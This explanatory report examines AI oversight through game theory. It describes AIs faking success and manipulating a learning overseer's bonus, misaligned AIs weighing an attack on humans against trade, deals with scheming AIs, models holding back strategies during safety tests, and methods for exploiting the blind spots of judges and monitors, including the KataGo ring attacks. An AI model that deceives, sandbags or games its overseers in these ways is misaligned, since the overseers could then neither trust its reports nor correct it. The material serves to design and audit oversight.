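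Guruganesh and colleagues leave open what happens when both sides learn. If only the overseer learns, the AI has the advantage. In the example of the project worth 20, without the option of faking, suppose the overseer doesn't know the AI's cost of effort, so it tries various bonuses and settles on whichever has brought in the most. An AI that foresees this can refuse to work for less than 9.9. At that bonus the overseer gains 8.08 on average, just above the 8 from paying nothing, and every other bonus does worse. The overseer therefore settles on 9.9, and the AI gains 6.92 instead of 1. The AI loses little by refusing at first, since at a bonus of 2.5 it gains the same with or without effort. An overseer who could estimate the cost of effort independently, for instance from the computing power it takes, could commit to a bonus of 2.6 and ignore the refusals.

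If the AI can also fake success, learning from experience misleads the overseer even more. At a bonus of 2.5, the overseer would record an average gain of 15.75 from an AI that fakes success and 14 from one that works, although the real gain from the one that fakes is 5.75.

### Trade as an alternative to conflict

So far, the overseer has controlled the AI and been able to enforce the contract. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask what contracts could do if an AI had different goals from people and a real chance of defeating them. In their model, humans and the AI each decide whether to attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is therefore each side's dominant strategy, even though both would be better off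 if neither attacked.

A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the contract. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, would be enough. These would work only if the AI gained more than 1,000 by working obediently for humans and humans gained more than 3,000 from its work. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the gains would be too small to meet both conditions.

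Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, such as computing time for a vaccine, each small enough for a court to enforce. If every trade gives each side a payoff of 3, after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have taken by attacking. They cite evidence that trade tends to reduce violence among people, including a study of Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other.

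The argument works only if the players are very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that adding it would generally just mean more trades. But if each side values the next trade at a fraction δ of the present one, endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. The same limit applies if δ is the chance that trading continues, so attacking is better if the risk of the relationship ending is more than 1 in 1,667 per trade. The payoffs are only illustrative, but any choice of payoffs implies a limit of this kind.

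Trade also must have no known end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would do better to attack before it. Each would then want to attack before the other did, and so on back to the start. An AI might foresee the end before people do, for instance by working out when it will no longer need human labour.

Better prediction can also change the terms of trade. In the model, a buyer values some goods at 6 and pays 3 for them, which leaves both sides with 3. Without the trade, each would have 1. An AI that could predict the highest price a human buyer would accept might charge 4.9, leaving the buyer with 1.1. Humans would then need 4,546 trades, instead of 1,667, before peace left them better off than an attack would.

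Even when trade is worth more than attacking, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be the only one that trusts the other. Suppose a long peace is worth 6,000 to each side. Trading is then the better choice only if a player thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. If peace is worth 30,000, the limit rises to about 96%, and Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large. They also argue that granting rights would show the AI that humans intend to cooperate. But an AI that predicts people perfectly is still not secure if people cannot predict it. If they think it will probably attack, they will attack first, and the AI will foresee that. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a general right to privacy partly because uncertainty about the other side's strength makes conflict more likely.

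The most direct objection to Salib and Goldstein's proposal is that rights would let an AI accumulate the resources it needs to defeat humans. They reply that an AI able to do so with almost no losses would be dangerous with or without rights, and that the law could make an AI's rights conditional on not building up its ability to do harm. They also argue that people could remain useful trading partners even to an AI that does everything better, as long as its time or computing power has more valuable uses than the work people can do for it. They concede that this argument fails if the AI's scarcest resource is something people need to survive, such as energy.

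### Paying AIs to cooperate

Other proposals would start sooner and require less legal change. In June 2025, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposed offering deals to misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. These AIs could help stop more dangerous ones built later. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes the usual bargain, in which AIs promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people promise to compensate them later if they turn out to have complied. Supporters reason that an AI with no way to cooperate is left with only uncooperative options. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the idea is still far outside mainstream debate, and experts disagree about what a deal would involve.

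Each side has to believe the other's promise. Let R be the promised payment and k the amount the AI gives up by complying. Let h be the probability that people really pay an AI that seems to have complied, and d the probability that they detect it if it has not. Complying gains the AI hR − k, and cheating gains it h(1 − d)R, so the AI does better by complying when

h × d > k/R.

The condition depends on the product of the two sides' credibility, h × d, so it fails if either side has none, however credible the other is. If complying costs the AI 30% of the promised payment, h × d must exceed 0.3.

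| Deal | Chance people pay (h) | Chance they detect cheating (d) | h × d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment now, conduct hard to verify | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Payment in ten years, with better ways to verify | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The same, but people are likely to back out | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Payment now, for a result anyone can verify | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Delaying payment gives people time to find out what the AI did, but also time to change their minds. Redwood Research calls credible commitment a fundamental challenge for these deals and notes that an AI unsure of being paid will need a more generous offer. In the third row, the payment would have to rise by more than a quarter. People are also more tempted to repudiate a larger debt, and an AI that predicts people well will take that into account. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that the problem is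 more tractable than earlier writers thought, and recommends focusing on deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon.

People also control much of what an AI sees and remembers, so it has trouble telling a real offer from a test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes this as a very vulnerable position and considers when people should not lie to AI systems. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* aims to let AI models trust a company's honest offers. An AI that can browse the internet freely has more evidence about whether an offer is real than one that sees only restricted text, because the whole internet is hard to fake convincingly. Another suggestion is a foundation with a legal duty to further the AIs' interests, so that payment would not depend on the goodwill of the company that made the promise.

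If the AI forecasts people accurately, declaring good faith won't make it trust them more, and they gain nothing from a promise they intend to break. People who would pay benefit from accurate forecasts because they can offer less. If they would pay 90% of the time but the AI puts the chance at 30%, they have to promise three times as much as they would if it forecast correctly to give it the same incentive.

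Good forecasting has the opposite effect on the AI's side of the contract. As with patterned checks, an average detection rate of 80% does little to deter an agent that can predict which breaches people will miss and choose those. For those breaches, d is close to zero, and no affordable payment makes complying the better choice.

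## Testing how exploitable an oversight scheme is

To find out how much a predictive agent could gain, a designer can look for the strategy that does best against the real overseer and compare the result with what the guarantee promised. The test has five steps:

1. State the promise in numbers, for example that the judge will accept at most 5% of wrong answers, or that the overseer will lose at most 1 per case.
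2. Fix the overseer's actual behaviour. If the overseer is an AI model, freeze its weights and instructions. If the overseers are people, collect their decisions and train a stand-in model to reproduce them.
3. Train an attacker against this fixed overseer, using the overseer's approval or payment as the reward.
4. Measure the outcome on tasks with known answers, and keep those answers out of the attacker's reward.
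5. Repair any weakness, then repeat the test with a new attacker.

A stand-in for people makes mistakes that people don't, and the attacker may learn to exploit those instead. Designers should therefore test the winning strategies on real people before drawing conclusions. These people should know that they are dealing with an AI, because this can change what they do. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people playing guessing games expected LLM opponents to be rational and cooperative.

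The debate training runs with frozen judges were partial tests of this kind, but had no numerical promise to compare the results with.

### Average results and worst cases

In a two-player zero-sum game, let u(b, s) be the opponent's expected payoff from playing b against the strategy s, and let v be the value of the game to the opponent. The exploitability of s is

E(s) = [max over b of u(b, s)] − v.

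The exploitability of a strategy s is zero if s is a minimax strategy and positive otherwise. Researchers can calculate it exactly in small games, but Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, which is far too many. In large games, an attacker trained against s gives a lower bound on exploitability, since the best possible opponent does at least as well as the attacker.

Ordinary tests measure average performance across opponents, while exploitability depends on the worst one. Suppose a program always beats 999 of 1,000 opponents and always loses to the other one. Its average win rate is 99.9%, but an opponent who knows about the weakness wins every game. Playing more games against typical opponents would not reveal how bad the worst case is.

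Most oversight games are not zero-sum, so a test should report both the AI's gain and the overseer's loss. In the earlier example of patterned checks, the AI gained 0.375 per case by predicting them, but the overseer's loss rose from 1 to 4.95. A designer who tracked only the AI's reward would have thought the problem was minor.

### How trained opponents beat KataGo

KataGo is a Go program created by David Wu. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and idealised versions of this training provably converge to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. It was also far stronger than any human player, so it seemed unusually hard to exploit.

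In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. They used the network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program that trains against itself predicts its opponent's moves as if the opponent played the way it does. The attackers learned only from their own side of the games.

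The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

They trained a second attacker against the repaired program. This attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% until shortly before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. If the players alternate colours, the value of the game is a 50% chance of winning, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage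 points out of a possible 50.

The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. It did not need an accurate forecast, since it predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo were not searching. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

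People had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before their own deliberate search found them.

### Later defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on a small share of games that started with the ring attack already under way. The known attacker soon stopped winning. After further training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

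In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the vulnerability.

| Defence | Against earlier attackers | Against a newly trained attacker |
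|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 91% of games at 512 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 81% at 512 positions per move |
| A different type of network | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker | Lost 78% at 65,536 positions per move |

The new attackers in the first two rows took about 6% and less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defenders. Most of the reliable attacks were again variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to counter, but the defended programs did not generalise from one to the next. The attacker in the first row used a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

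The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that beat the nine-round program when it searched 512 positions per move won only 4% of games when it searched 4,096, and more training did not help the attacker. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power compared with finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against enough varied attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program, but nobody knows how many attacks that would take.

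*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs lost much less often to an existing ring attacker. This does not show how the network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

Wu says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because its developers added many more examples to its training. But Wu considers the underlying research problem unsolved, because unusual combinations of features can still produce positions the network misjudges.

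Two events in the summer of 2026 show that a Go program can be strong in ordinary play and still be exploitable. In July, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). He won the deciding game with cautious, conventional play, and commentators treated the match as a remarkable human success. In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best Go programs by playing as if they barely knew the game, even after giving the program nine stones. He said this works through a bug, not through real strength (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026).

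### Why a failed search proves little

If an attacker finds an exploit, the guarantee has failed for that overseer, but if it finds none, either the overseer is robust or the search was too weak. In the nine-round experiment, three intermediate versions of KataGo seemed to resist the attackers trained against them. The final attacker then beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. Similarly, Wang and colleagues wrote several simple attacks by hand, which worked poorly against the program that their trained attacker beat almost every time.

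How much a failed search should reassure a designer depends on how likely the search was to find a serious weakness if the overseer had one. Suppose the designer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. If the search would find such a weakness 95% of the time, failure lowers that probability to about 5%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, failure lowers the probability to about 44%.

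Designers can estimate the search's success rate by planting known weaknesses in copies of the overseer and counting how many it finds. The estimate will be too high if the planted weaknesses are easier to find than the real ones. Repeating a failed search helps less than it seems to, because runs that start from the same model may miss the same strategies.

The attacker may also not try its best strategies. When the model under test plays the attacker, the result depends on which strategies it explores in training, and Buhl and colleagues' safety case has no confident way to rule out that the model is holding some back. It might even find the planted weaknesses and leave the real ones alone. Other attackers, such as separately trained models, ordinary search programs and people, reduce this dependence but may be less capable than the model the designer is worried about.

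A designer should also give the attacker at least as much information as the deployed AI will have. An AI that has read thousands of a reviewer's past decisions could find weaknesses that an attacker who hasn't read them would miss.

### How well models predict a particular counterpart

A language model can answer many game theory questions correctly without being able to predict what other players will do. In the guessing game, it can give the equilibrium answer of 0, but to win in Nagel's classroom experiments it would have had to estimate how far the other players would reason.

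The number of players also affects what a guessing game can test. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) had language models replay an experiment first run with students and professionals, and disguised the game's description so that the models could not rely on published analyses. But the game had only two players, so the lower guess always won. Guessing 0 is never worse than any other choice in such a game, so a model can play perfectly without predicting its opponent.

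Some models do seem to play from memory. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), larger models generally reasoned more deeply in the guessing game across the range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but a 32-billion-parameter model settled on one constant answer. The paper found no sign that the models adjusted their depth to the other players, and concludes that they recalled a level of reasoning that their training associated with that type of game. These models were small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about what the best models can do.

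Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, separated recall from prediction more carefully. They wanted games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different choice, so that the depth can be inferred from the choice. Many familiar games don't meet this requirement. If two players divide a pile of items and each claims whatever the other leaves, a player who thinks two steps ahead makes the same claim as one who doesn't think ahead.

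In one of their new games, five players sit in a ring and each requests a number from 1 to 20. A player gets a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. If level-0 players request 20, successive levels request

17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13,

and then 20 again. A model that just keeps subtracting 3 will go wrong at the fourth step.

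Zhang and Sarkar tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B) on this game and three others, against opponents whose depth of reasoning ranged from level 0 to level 9. In one condition, they gave the model its opponent's level. In the other, they gave it only 30 of the opponent's past choices, which included random errors, and it had to infer the level.

The models were accurate when they knew the opponent's depth. Their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from miscalculating the best response at each step. When they had to infer the depth from past choices, accuracy fell sharply, and the size of the drop varied widely between games. Models did substantially better when they explicitly considered the opponent's thinking in their written reasoning.

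A predictive agent has to do the harder of these tasks, since nobody will tell it how its overseer reasons. The results suggest that these models could calculate a best response to an overseer more reliably than identify what kind of overseer they faced. However, the opponents were simulated players who followed level-k rules, unlike real overseers. A deployed AI may also have far more than 30 decisions to learn from, as well as the overseer's written explanations. Stronger models already existed when the study appeared, so these results probably understate what the best systems can do.

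None of these games tests a model's ability to forecast a judge's verdict, which matters most in debate. A useful test of this ability has the model pick the wrong answers it thinks the judge is most likely to accept. If the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers in general but 70% of the ones the model picks, the model can predict the judge's mistakes, and the 20% figure greatly understates the risk. Overall forecasting accuracy is a poor measure by comparison. If a judge accepts 80% of all answers, a model can be right 80% of the time by always predicting acceptance, without knowing anything about the judge's mistakes.

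### Auditing a critic and a judge

Before using debate, a designer can also check whether a critic can help a particular judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes auditing whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims for itself or only summarises them.

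The study tested five pairs of AI models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote an answer and the weaker one judged it. A second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. The study compared this setup with consultancy, in which the answering model explained its own answer without a critic.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

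The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1 (on a 100-point scale) and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the answer themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
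| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, and the differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to report.

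Debate helped mostly by getting judges to reject wrong answers. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. The whole gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not provide the same benefit.

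An auditor who asked the more obvious question, whether the stronger model is better at checking answers than at producing them, would have made the wrong forecast. The stronger model was better at checking in all five pairings, but this did not guarantee that debate would help, because the critic has to be better than the particular judge it is paired with.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions held or failed together in every pairing, so the experiment cannot show whether either is enough alone. The gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

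In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and found that debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the new successes, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 on mathematics in consultancy and 0.746 in debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer. Debate avoided the harm done by a one-sided explanation but was no better than giving the judge no arguments.

The update also casts doubt on how independently the judges reached their verdicts. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it got right) fell from 0.875 to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were largely approving whatever the critic said, despite instructions to check. The high checking rates in the table do not contradict this, because they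 cover only correct verdicts. An audit should therefore also examine cases where the critic misled the judge.

One critic objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject in more equal proportions, which debate encourages. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect would explain only about one point of the 14-point difference for the stronger Qwen pairing on programming. The gains were also significant on Youden's J, which is the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Any judge who guesses scores zero on this measure.

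The same person objected that a critic who is free to agree is not really an adversary. Nobody trained these critics to win, so a pairing could pass the audit and still fail after the critic learns in training to mislead the judge. Designers would need to repeat the audit during training.

### Separating a judge's bias from a lack of discernment

For human judges, one proposal is to use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The proposal treats each sub-claim in a debate as a separate trial, in which the judge rates whether the sub-claim is true and how confident they are. If H is the share of true sub-claims the judge accepts and F is the share of false ones, the judge's sensitivity is

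d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A judge who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0.

Suppose a judge accepts 84% of true sub-claims and 16% of false ones, which gives a d′ of about 2. After training, the debaters get the judge to accept half of the false ones. The remedy depends on how many true ones the judge now accepts. If the judge accepts 98% of them, d′ is still about 2. The debaters have made the judge more lenient, and stricter instructions might fix the problem. If the judge still accepts 84%, d′ has fallen to about 1. The judge has become worse at telling true from false, and being stricter would mean rejecting many more true sub-claims.

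A related measure, meta-d′, shows in the same units as d′ how well a judge's confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones. If meta-d′ is far below d′, the judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, and a designer should not give confident judges extra weight in a vote.

The proposal also involves fine-tuning one debater on data from psychology experiments, to make it better at exploiting human biases, and training a third model on the same data to flag manipulative sub-claims. The judge would see those sub-claims with a warning or not at all. This design is untested. Models trained on such data can predict people's choices in many laboratory tasks, but it is unclear whether they can recognise manipulation in a free-form argument. A model that flags too much would also deprive the judge of honest evidence.

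An average d′ has the same weakness as an average checking rate, because a debater can steer towards the kind of claim that the judge is worst at assessing. Designers should calculate d′ separately for each recognisable kind of claim, and compare d′ on ordinary arguments with d′ on arguments that a trained debater has chosen.

### Measurements to ask for

| Measurement | What the result would show |
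|---|---|
| Overseer's loss against a trained attacker, compared with the promised loss | A higher loss means the guarantee does not hold for this overseer. |
| Attacker's success as its computing budget grows | If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the true exploitability is probably higher. |
| Share of planted weaknesses that the search finds | If the share is low, failing to find real weaknesses means little. |
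| Success of a newly trained attacker after each repair | If it still wins, the repair stopped one attack and left the weakness in place. |
| How often the judge accepts wrong answers that the AI picked, compared with random wrong answers | A large difference means the AI can predict the judge's mistakes. |
| Critic's accuracy compared with the judge's when the judge sees only the answer | If the critic is no better, debate is unlikely to help this judge. |
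| Judge's accuracy when the critic is wrong | A steep fall suggests that the judge is repeating the critic's opinion, although harder questions may explain part of it. |
| Human judges' d′ for each kind of claim, before and after debaters train | A fall means the debaters have made truth harder to recognise. If d′ is stable but judges accept more false claims, they have become too lenient. |
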